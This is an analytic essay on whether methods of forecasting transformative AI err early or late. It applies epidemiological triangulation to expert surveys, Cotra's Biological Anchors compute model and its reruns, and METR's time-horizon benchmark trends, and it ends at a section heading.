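# Which way each method of forecasting transformative AI tends to err

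## What it means for a forecasting method to err early or late

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy introduced the definition in 2016, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organization RAND. Some forecasters estimate when transformative AI will arrive by working out how much computation it would need and when someone could afford that much. Others extend trends in test scores or reason from how often comparable things have happened before. Still others survey AI researchers, consult panels of practiced forecasters, or infer dates from market prices and the public statements of company heads. As of December 2026 transformative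 AI had not arrived, so nobody can yet judge any of these dates right or wrong.

Many of these forecasts can be summarized by a median date, the year by which the forecaster sees a 50% chance that transformative AI will have arrived. A method has an early bias if its dates tend to fall before the true one, which means it overestimates the pace of AI, and a late bias if they tend to fall after it.

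### Two forecasts of 2047

In 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked a similar question of superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Their median, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, was also 2047.

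The superforecaster panel and the researchers, surveyed by different organizations, both gave 2047, but they were dating different events, so the shared year doesn't show that they agree. The panel was asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labor. The researchers were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which must also do physical work and must be cheaper than people. The panel's event is probably easier overall, although the 90th-percentile bar makes it harder in one respect. If so, the superforecasters expect slower progress than the researchers did, because they gave an easier event the same date.

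The panel's dates also assume that AGI comes before 2100 at all. Its AI experts, whose median was 2050, typically put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so 2050 is closer to their 40% date than to their 50% date, and without the assumption their median would fall later. (This treats the median panelist as a single person, which is only roughly right.)

### Bias and random error

One can write any forecast date as a sum:

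forecast date = true date + bias + random error

A method's bias shifts its forecasts in one direction, while its random error differs from one forecast to the next. Averaging forecasts reduces only the random error. Suppose a method's dates are ten years late on average, and individual forecasts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15 years. The average of 100 independent forecasts then has a standard deviation of 1.5 years, but it is still ten years late on average. Close agreement among many users of one method is therefore no evidence that the method is unbiased.

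A single outcome is not enough to establish whether a method tends to err early or late. A forecaster whose median is 2047 gives half the probability to earlier years, so the arrival of transformative AI in 2038 would not by itself prove a late bias.

Random error also complicates comparisons between methods. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, notes that a difference in bias shows up only when it is large relative to the random error. AI Impacts' date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. When one series can shift by thirteen years in a year, an exact match with another forecast depends partly on when the questions were asked.

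### Triangulation in epidemiology

Sarma and colleagues describe surveys, prediction markets and compute models as independent approaches, and argue that their shared shift toward earlier dates strengthens the signal. Epidemiologists have worked out in some detail when this kind of argument holds. They often cannot run the ideal experiment, such as randomly assigning people to smoke for decades, so they combine evidence from imperfect studies.

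Their name for this is triangulation, after the surveyor's way of calculating an inaccessible distance from others that are easier to measure. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define it as integrating results from several approaches whose key sources of potential bias differ and are largely unrelated. They propose five minimum criteria, which in plain words are:

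1. Compare at least two approaches, preferably more, whose main sources of bias differ and have nothing to do with one another.
2. Make sure that all of them address the same causal question.
3. Allow for how long, and when in life, the people in each study had contact with the suspected cause.
4. Name the main sources of bias in each approach.
5. State, where possible, which way each bias pushes the result, and ideally include approaches whose biases push in opposite directions.

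Opposite directions matter because biases alone would then drive the results apart. If the results agree anyway, bias becomes a poor explanation for them.

Applying several statistical methods to one dataset does not count as triangulation. A researcher can adjust for differences between exposed and unexposed people by sorting them into strata, by weighting them, or by matching people with similar estimated chances of exposure. These techniques make different assumptions, but if participants misreported how much they drank, or nobody recorded their income, all of them will give much the same wrong answer. Lawlor and colleagues see some value in such exercises as a check on modeling assumptions. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Triangulation in Environmental Epidemiology for EPA Human Health Assessments* (2022), the epidemiologist Neil Pearce likewise distinguished sensitivity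 analysis, which varies the assumptions within one dataset, from triangulation, which compares different datasets. The MR Dictionary, a glossary of genetic epidemiology, defines triangulation more broadly and includes several methods applied to the same data. The stricter definition suits AI forecasting better, because forecasters borrow one another's inputs.

Studies with different designs can share a fault. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, and certain variants of the gene *HMGCR* lower it through the same biological pathway. The effect of cholesterol on heart disease can therefore be estimated from either a drug trial or a genetic study. But if statins also affect the heart in some other way, the variants probably do too, and both estimates will wrongly include that extra effect.

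### Bowel cancer: opposed biases

Lawlor and colleagues illustrate opposite biases with research into the causes of bowel cancer. Investigators ask patients about a past exposure, such as a food, and ask the same questions of a comparison group without the disease. If that group comes from the general population, memory is likely to bias the result, because patients tend to over-report whatever they believe to be a risk factor. This exaggerates the food's apparent effect.

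The investigators can instead compare bowel cancer patients with people who have other cancers. Selective memory is then less of a problem, since both groups are ill. But the food may also cause some of those other cancers, in which case the comparison group will have eaten a lot of it too. That shrinks the difference between the groups and moves the result toward no effect.

If risk rises by a similar amount against both comparison groups, neither bias can easily explain the increase. If the two results differ, the true effect probably lies between the estimate with a known upward bias and the one with a known downward bias, as Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025) note in *Evidence triangulation in health research*. Both inferences depend on having the directions of bias right, and the comparison will mislead if both groups distort the result the same way for reasons nobody noticed.

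### Blood pressure: a wrong prediction

Another of their examples had a less clear-cut result. Ference and colleagues had compared three estimates of how much a 10 mmHg lower systolic blood pressure reduces the risk of coronary heart disease. Lawlor and colleagues worked out which way each estimate should err.

| Approach | Average time at lower pressure | Expected bias | Size of effect found |
|---|---|---|---|
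| Observation of 958,074 adults | 13.2 years | Exaggerates, because body fat and height also affect heart disease | Middle |
| Drug trials with 109,797 participants | 4.6 years | Exaggerates, because the figure includes an effect of lower diastolic pressure | Smallest |
| Genetic study with 22,223 patients and 64,762 controls | 54.9 years (whole life) | Little or none | Largest |

If bias had caused the differences, the genetic estimate should have been the smallest, but it was the largest. The order of the results matches the length of exposure. People with the relevant gene variants have had lower blood pressure all their lives, while trial participants had it for under five years. After allowing for this, Lawlor and colleagues judged the three estimates broadly consistent. The failed prediction about bias revealed that the studies had measured the effects of different amounts of exposure.

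The obvious worry is that researchers can explain away almost any mismatch after the fact. Length of exposure does at least account for the order of all three results, and it fits with arterial disease building up over years. This kind of explanation worked less well in the paper's example on mothers' blood glucose and babies' birthweight, which ended with a call for more evidence. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that researchers with many approaches and possible analyses can pick the findings that suit them. They suggest registering a protocol before the analysis begins.

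### Applying the criteria to AI dates

The hardest requirement to meet is that the forecasts answer the same question. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, when every occupation could be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement over dates to gaps like this one, and they distinguish three stages: a capable system exists somewhere, people use it widely, and its effects on society become measurable. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software may spread much faster, but a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labor until 2045 could still both be right.

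A forecast of a narrower event can have an earlier date without being biased. Sarma and colleagues observe that forecasting platforms have to choose criteria that somebody can check, which makes the target easier, and they call the resulting shift a bias. It seems clearer to distinguish an easier target from a biased forecast. Such a forecast may be quite accurate about its own event, and the early bias arises when a reader treats its date as the date of transformative AI. When the forecast was made also matters, because a forecaster in 2026 has seen things that a survey respondent in 2023 had not.

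There are fewer independent forecasts of transformative AI than the total number suggests, because some share estimates or evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists two well-known medians: 2052 from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 study of computing requirements, and 2043 from a 2023 model by Tom Davidson. Davidson built on Cotra's estimate of how much computation training would take, so an error in that estimate moves both dates in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues cite an "independent" European assessment that arrived at 2030 to 2040 or earlier, but it drew on the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious about forecasts from AI companies, because the companies with the largest investments often also announce the earliest dates, and the investments and forecasts seem to confirm each other.

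How much confidence to take from agreement between methods depends on the direction of their errors. If some methods err early and others late, their agreement can narrow the range of plausible dates. Gutierrez and colleagues warn that if all the biases run in the same direction, agreement may add no confidence. Methods that all underestimate the pace of AI, for example, could agree closely on a date that is much too late. Anyone comparing methods should therefore commit to a direction of error for each before checking whether the dates agree. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, with researchers choosing complementary approaches before they run them. Nobody chose the existing AI forecasts that way, which puts AI forecasting at a disadvantage.

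### Evidence from workings and evidence from the record

One way to judge whether a method errs early or late is to reason from how it works. For example, a straight extrapolation of past progress doesn't account for AI speeding up AI research or for a plateau, so its forecast will be too late if AI speeds up research and too early if progress stalls. This reasoning applies directly to the forecast date of transformative AI, but it may not settle the direction of the error until someone argues that one possibility is more likely.

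The other way is to check a method's short-run record by comparing its predictions for dates already past with what happened. This is similar to what epidemiologists call a positive control, a known effect that any reliable method should detect. Recent forecasts have tended to err late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found nearly all of them too slow, with company leaders the main exception. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 32% by the end of 2026, but AI systems had reached 94% by September.

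This applies less clearly to the arrival of transformative AI. The misses are not independent evidence, since Todd traces many of the personal ones to a single uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd also reports having corrected for it by the end of 2025, and forecasters who have noticed a bias may not repeat it.

So far, people with different long-run views have also had similar short-run accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 forecasters, and those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risks in a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute scored on 38 resolved questions. This second result is only indirect evidence, because those views were about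 catastrophe rather than when AI milestones will arrive.

Part of the reason may be that people disagree about what the tests measure. Someone can expect scores to climb quickly and still give a late date for HLMI because real work is less tidy than test problems. Rapid progress on the tests is consistent with that view. Evidence from outside the tests is mixed. The forecasters in Epoch AI's study expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. But most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and they were right. The definition of transformative AI requires effects on that scale, and forecasts of those effects do not yet show a late bias.

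## Compute estimates: the Biological Anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that tried to date transformative AI. It estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when an AI project could afford that much. A transformative model is a single AI model whose copies, running in large numbers, would amount to transformative AI. The resulting date is the year in which someone could pay for the training, and the world might change some time after that.

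### How much computation, and when someone can afford it

Cotra counted computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The human brain does the equivalent of perhaps 10¹⁵ of these per second. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would need about ten times as many, because human designs tend to be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. That much is already available: Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary of the report and the dispute over it, that a Japanese supercomputer could do 10¹⁷ per second. The expensive part is training, for which Cotra used a formula:

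training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model uses for one second of experience, about 10¹⁶ FLOP. N is the number of training examples, which Cotra expected to rise almost in proportion to model size. H, the horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word, or years for learning to run a company. Cotra was most uncertain about H and used three ranges for it, which produced three of the six anchors.

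The other three anchors come more directly from biology. The lifetime anchor starts from what one brain computes between birth and age 32, about 10²⁴ FLOP, and Cotra centered her estimate a thousand times higher. The genome anchor gives the model only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that, over 10¹⁶ seconds, about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any moment, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

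The medians below are from Epoch AI's summary of the report, and the weights are Cotra's judgments of how likely each anchor is to be right.

| Anchor | Median training requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of one person | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (hours to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
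| Neural network, long horizon (months to years) | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra also discounted the low end of every anchor. The largest training run of 2019 used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute or slightly more could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have built one already. Cotra therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

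Three trends determine when the requirement becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. From these trends and the computation requirement, she estimated a 10% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

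### Why the date could be too early

The best-known early forecast made with this method was much too early. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. Computers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a brain-sized program but not the far larger amount needed to train it. Cotra included training, but may have left out something else that nobody has thought to count.

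Scott Alexander illustrated the worry with an imaginary Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and that ships keep getting longer. With no idea of a rocket, the scientist extrapolates the trend and predicts that the first spaceship will arrive in the year ships become as long as the moon. The argument is that, similarly, no amount of computation helps people who don't know how to make a machine think.

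Cotra's answer was that ignorance can be treated as inefficiency, because a developer with no good ideas could in principle rerun something like natural selection until it produced intelligence. The model includes the evolution anchor for this reason, and it counts better ideas as algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute required. The answer works as long as a developer without those ideas would need less than about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra put the chance that more would be needed at 10%, and added that 25% would be defensible.

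Kannegieter makes a similar objection to a later model that uses Cotra's premise, arguing that abstract reasoning still needs a major breakthrough or two and that shortages of training data or disruption to the chip supply could also slow progress. A reviewer replying to Cotra's post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, thought the framework could accommodate such objections. Someone who believes data is the main constraint can raise the estimated requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with one for data collection. But Cotra's published median of 2052 doesn't include that adjustment, so anyone who expects a data shortage has reason to think it too early.

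The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist objected that the whole model rested on one assumption, that Moore's law (the long decline in the price of computation) would continue. If it does, there will eventually be enough computation for anything, even replaying evolution. Cotra did assume that the price would level off after a millionfold fall. But at the assumed rate of one halving every 2.5 years, that fall takes about fifty years, so the limit has little effect on the median forecast. The assumed rate was also generous, since prices had recently been halving only every three to four years.

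In 2022 Alexander tried more pessimistic assumptions. Compute prices would halve every 3.5 years, the spending ceiling would drop to 0.1% of GDP, and the economy would grow by 2% a year instead of 3%. Alexander also changed the weights and assumed faster algorithmic progress, which brings the forecast date forward. Together, these changes moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2052 to about 2065.

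### Why it could be too late

The enormous numbers at the top of the table create less late bias than one might expect, because a median depends on how much weight lies above it, not how far above. Raising the evolution anchor from 10⁴¹ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP would barely move it. The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 35%. Those that require more, together with the 10% for "more than any of these", also total 35%, so the two groups roughly cancel. Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor leaves the result almost unchanged.

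Algorithmic progress is a better candidate. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, reasoning that researchers can improve a simple benchmark directly, while progress toward a transformative model would have to come from improvements made for other purposes. Cotra acknowledges that this input got the least research time of the four main ones, and that readers might reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

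*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, a 2021 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gives a more general argument that the report's forecasts are biased late. Yudkowsky thought the anchors were uninformative. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but that figure doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive, and computation is no better a guide when nobody knows how the first AGI will use it. Yudkowsky also rejected the assumption that new ideas reduce the computation needed at a steady rate. Cotra's rates imply that algorithms became perhaps fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, but no one could have reproduced the AI of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times the computing power.

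This alone only widens the uncertainty, since a missing idea could delay AI by decades, as happened with Moravec's forecast. But Yudkowsky argued that the estimate errs toward being too late, because transformative AI arrives by whichever route works first. If scaling up deep learning would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers have thirty years to find something better. Cotra's date for one route is therefore at best an upper limit. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to need less compute, because they would learn less like evolution, by blind trial, and more like a child.

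The upper-limit argument seems right, provided that the date for the deep learning route is not too early. If that route fails altogether, it sets no upper limit. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the weaknesses that critics had raised but still found the method useful, roughly for setting bounds on timelines. Cotra thought the direction of error changes with the date. In Epoch AI's summary of her view, the model overestimates the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because of unforeseen obstacles such as regulation, and underestimates it in the long term, because people will have found other routes by then.

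### Checking the growth rates

These arguments are inconclusive, but some of the inputs have since been tested. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares forecasters' assumptions about the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a successor model, assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Epoch AI's data show that it grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, with physical computation growing by a factor of 3.6 and algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient.

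A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. In 2020 the largest training runs used about 10²³ FLOP, and the middle of Cotra's range was around 10³⁵, so the gap was twelve orders of magnitude. At a growth factor of g per year, crossing it takes

years = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

which is 21.6 years at 3.6 times a year and 11.7 years at 10.7 times. Counting from 2020, the first rate reaches the target in about 2042 and the second in about 2032. The full model reaches it later than the first figure suggests because it lets spending growth slow after 2025 and eventually stop, and it limits the total gain from algorithms. Cotra's settings for the years after 2025, multiplied together, come to only about 2.5 times a year. At that rate twelve orders of magnitude take about thirty years.

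The same arithmetic shows why the anchors have received more attention than they deserve. If compute grows 3.6 times a year, a requirement a thousand times larger delays the date by only 5.4 years. This also explains why four of the six anchors, each taken alone, gave dates within twenty years of 2050, a result that made Alexander uneasy in 2022. All six anchors use much the same assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

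About three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from underestimating algorithmic progress. The forecasters expected algorithms to improve by around 30% a year, while Epoch AI estimates 200%. Cotra's decision to slow the measured trend explains less than a third of that difference. Even the measured trend, a 16-month halving time, amounts to only about 70% a year, so the main problem was the evidence available in 2020.

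Spending has also grown faster than the report assumed. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Cotra had assumed growth of about 1.4 times a year from 2025. The comparison is loose, because the companies' totals include running models for customers and Cotra's figure was for a single training run. But the difference is large, and it again suggests that the forecast was too slow.

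### Davidson's model and Crox's rerun

Davidson's successor model, published with Open Philanthropy in 2023, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. In the simulation, AI that can do part of research and development speeds up further progress, a feedback that Cotra had left out. Including this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

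In February 2025 John Crox published what Astral Codex Ten calls a report card on Davidson's model. He reran the model with newer figures, and it gave a date of about 2030 for AI able to automate the whole economy. Alexander attributes this date to corrected growth rates, but Crox also changed another input. He started from an online version of the model that gave 2040, and faster growth alone brought the date forward only to late 2034.

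The rest came from Crox's estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Under Davidson's assumptions about how automation rises with effective compute, this lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Together the two changes moved the forecast to late 2028, and Crox's scenarios, which ran from 2026 to 2035, averaged 2030. The growth rates are based on measurements, but the 2.5% is one person's estimate of something very hard to measure, so the agreement between Crox's 2030 average and other current forecasts supports the method less than it first appears to. The most aggressive scenario, in which every task is automated by the end of 2026, will almost certainly prove wrong.

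### Could the original date have been a social convention?

In an Astral Codex Ten exchange, one commenter on the retrospective doubted that a single bad parameter caused the error. The commenter suggested that social pressure may have more or less fixed a respectable-sounding date in advance, so that if the algorithmic figure had been higher, something else would have shifted to compensate. Yudkowsky had hinted at this with "Platt's law", the observation that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away, and Cotra's date was 32 years away.

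Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice, since the Hernandez and Brown study was nearly the only evidence on algorithmic progress at the time. The commenter pointed to Cotra's 2022 update, which moved the median to 2040 through about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had attributed these changes mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events. So reasonable variants of the model could have given earlier dates from the start.

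As the commenter acknowledged, this suspicion is hard to test. A bias toward "thirty years from now" also wouldn't always err in the same direction, since it would make a forecast too early if transformative AI is fifty years away and too late if it is ten years away.

The report was also overconfident. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn noticed that it used single values instead of ranges for important inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

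### Measuring algorithmic progress

The check on Cotra's inputs depends on Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and such estimates can be wrong in either direction. Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how much computation different models needed to reach a given level of performance, and the result depends on which level and which models they choose.

Astral Codex Ten quotes a chess example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about one-fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by a factor of far more than 1,000, which makes software look like the smaller factor. But software looks much more important for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs can't reach it with any realistic amount of hardware. Matching AlexNet was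 a similarly easy target, and later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

The choice of models can also mislead researchers. Suppose that physical computation grows 3.6 times a year and algorithms improve 3 times a year, and that a researcher tries to separate the two by comparing models released in the same year. If the developers with ten times the computation also have algorithms twice as good, the researcher will credit computation with the effect of both. They will then attribute too much of the progress over time to computation and estimate algorithmic progress at only about 1.7 times a year.

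The opposite happens if the most efficient algorithms appear in small models, perhaps because developers with little hardware have more need of them. If models with ten times the computation have algorithms half as good, computation seems less useful than it is, and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress rises to a factor of about 8.4 a year, although the true factor is 3 in both cases.

Cotra's growth rates were too low, even with this uncertainty. Physical computation alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, which matches the older models' forecast for computation and algorithms combined. Any algorithmic progress at all therefore puts actual growth above that forecast.

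### Which way the method errs

Cotra's inputs therefore bias the 2052 date late, judging by a short record of about six years. The generous assumption about hardware prices pushed the date earlier, but by much too little to compensate. The record is weaker evidence about the next decade, because spending cannot quadruple every year for long. At that pace, Anthropic, which now spends nearly $40 billion a year, would pass 1% of American GDP, or roughly $300 billion, in about a year and a half. Someone who replaces Cotra's slow growth with the recent pace and extends it through the 2030s will probably get a date that is too early.

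The separate assumption that enough computation suffices is so far almost untested. If effective compute has kept growing by a factor of 10.7 a year since 2020, the largest training runs now use the equivalent of about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of the lifetime anchor, which had a weight of only 5%, but below the medians of all the other anchors. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of employees. Either too little computation or a missing ingredient could explain this result.

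Alexander believes the short-horizon anchor has already been ruled out, because AI systems can now complete tasks that take people hours, by METR's time-horizon measure, and are still not AGI. But Cotra's horizon describes the feedback a model gets in training, and a model trained on short horizons may still be able to do long tasks. The amount of compute required is as uncertain as it was in 2020.

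If computation is not enough to produce transformative AI, every date from this family of models is too early, even with better growth figures. Crox's version corrects the known late bias but keeps the untested premise that computation is enough, so any remaining error is more likely to make its date too early than too late. Cotra's original has both faults, which push its date in opposite directions.

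## Benchmark trends: METR's time horizon

Compute estimates don't establish what a model trained with a given amount of computation will be able to do. Forecasters can avoid that question by measuring what AI systems already do and extending the trend. The best-known series of such measurements comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

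Most benchmarks stop at 100%, and it is hard to tell what a score of 70% means for the economy. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which have no upper limit, so a forecaster can pick a length that seems to matter, such as a year's work, and calculate when the trend reaches it.

### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

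ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₁₀(T)

Here p is the chance of success, T is the time a human takes to do the task, and a and b are numbers fitted separately for each model. The 50% horizon is the value of T at which the curve crosses p = 0.5. The 80% horizon is shorter, and how much shorter depends on b, the steepness of the curve. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdko pointed out at the time.

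A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI can work alone, as people often assume. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than humans do. An agent also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a new hire would be, so an employee who knew the project would need less time.

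### The latest values

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At the 80% success level, Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*.

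*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports results from METR's new evaluations, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

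The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts and which tasks are used. In version 1.1, it was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. The older task set gave 165 days from 2023. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for newer models, which steepened the line.

The human times are another weak point. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with various assumptions about these times. The horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong.

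### From three hours to a year of work

A work-year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from the 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 ÷ 3.1) ≈ 9.3

and requiring three work-years instead adds log₂(3), or about 1.6.

| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
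| 7 months (trend since 2019) | October 2031 | September 2032 |

The choice of doubling time affects the forecast date much more than the accuracy of the starting point does. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter than METR measured, the date moves later by 1.2 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes four months. Changing the doubling time from four months to seven moves the date later by more than two years.

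Nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to transformative AI. The AI Futures Project's forecasts use the horizon needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The project's forecasters concede that it is unclear which horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A company can also automate its programming without much change in the rest of the economy. The 2029 date is therefore likely to be too early as a forecast of transformative AI, even if the trend holds exactly.

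### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people, unstated expectations and results that no program can score. METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most work and that agents do worse as tasks get messier. It also expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

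Training probably widens the gap. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, so it is easiest to use where a computer can recognize success, which is also where METR can most easily test. METR takes precautions to keep its private tasks private, but training on the same kind of task would be enough to widen the gap. If part of the acceleration since 2024 came from companies moving money into this training, that part will fade once the shift is complete.

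The November evaluations included some tasks that are harder to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year, so their judgment is improving too. METR's Matt Putz doubts it will be easy to establish a trend for such tasks.

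Companies have begun to publish figures on their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons benchmarks predict for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam had no METR measurements for the models and inferred the benchmark-based horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

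A constant gap would change the forecast less than these ratios suggest. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's more serious argument is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Naam's figures put that horizon at about 12 minutes. From there, OpenAI's agents would reach a work-year in early 2031 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in mid-2034 if it doubled every seven. Four months of data from one company is too little to show which rate is right.

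The 80% level may also exaggerate the gap. Some real requests fail whatever their length, because a file is missing or the demand is impossible, and a few of those can keep an agent below 80% even on short tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Their 50% horizon is therefore probably a few hours, perhaps ten to twenty times shorter than the work week that METR's tasks suggest.

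These comparisons all suggest that models' time horizons are longer on benchmarks than on real work. Epoch AI's trial on its own work tasks suggests the same, because the six models that fell short included the two at the top of the capabilities index (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### Thousands of tasks outside software

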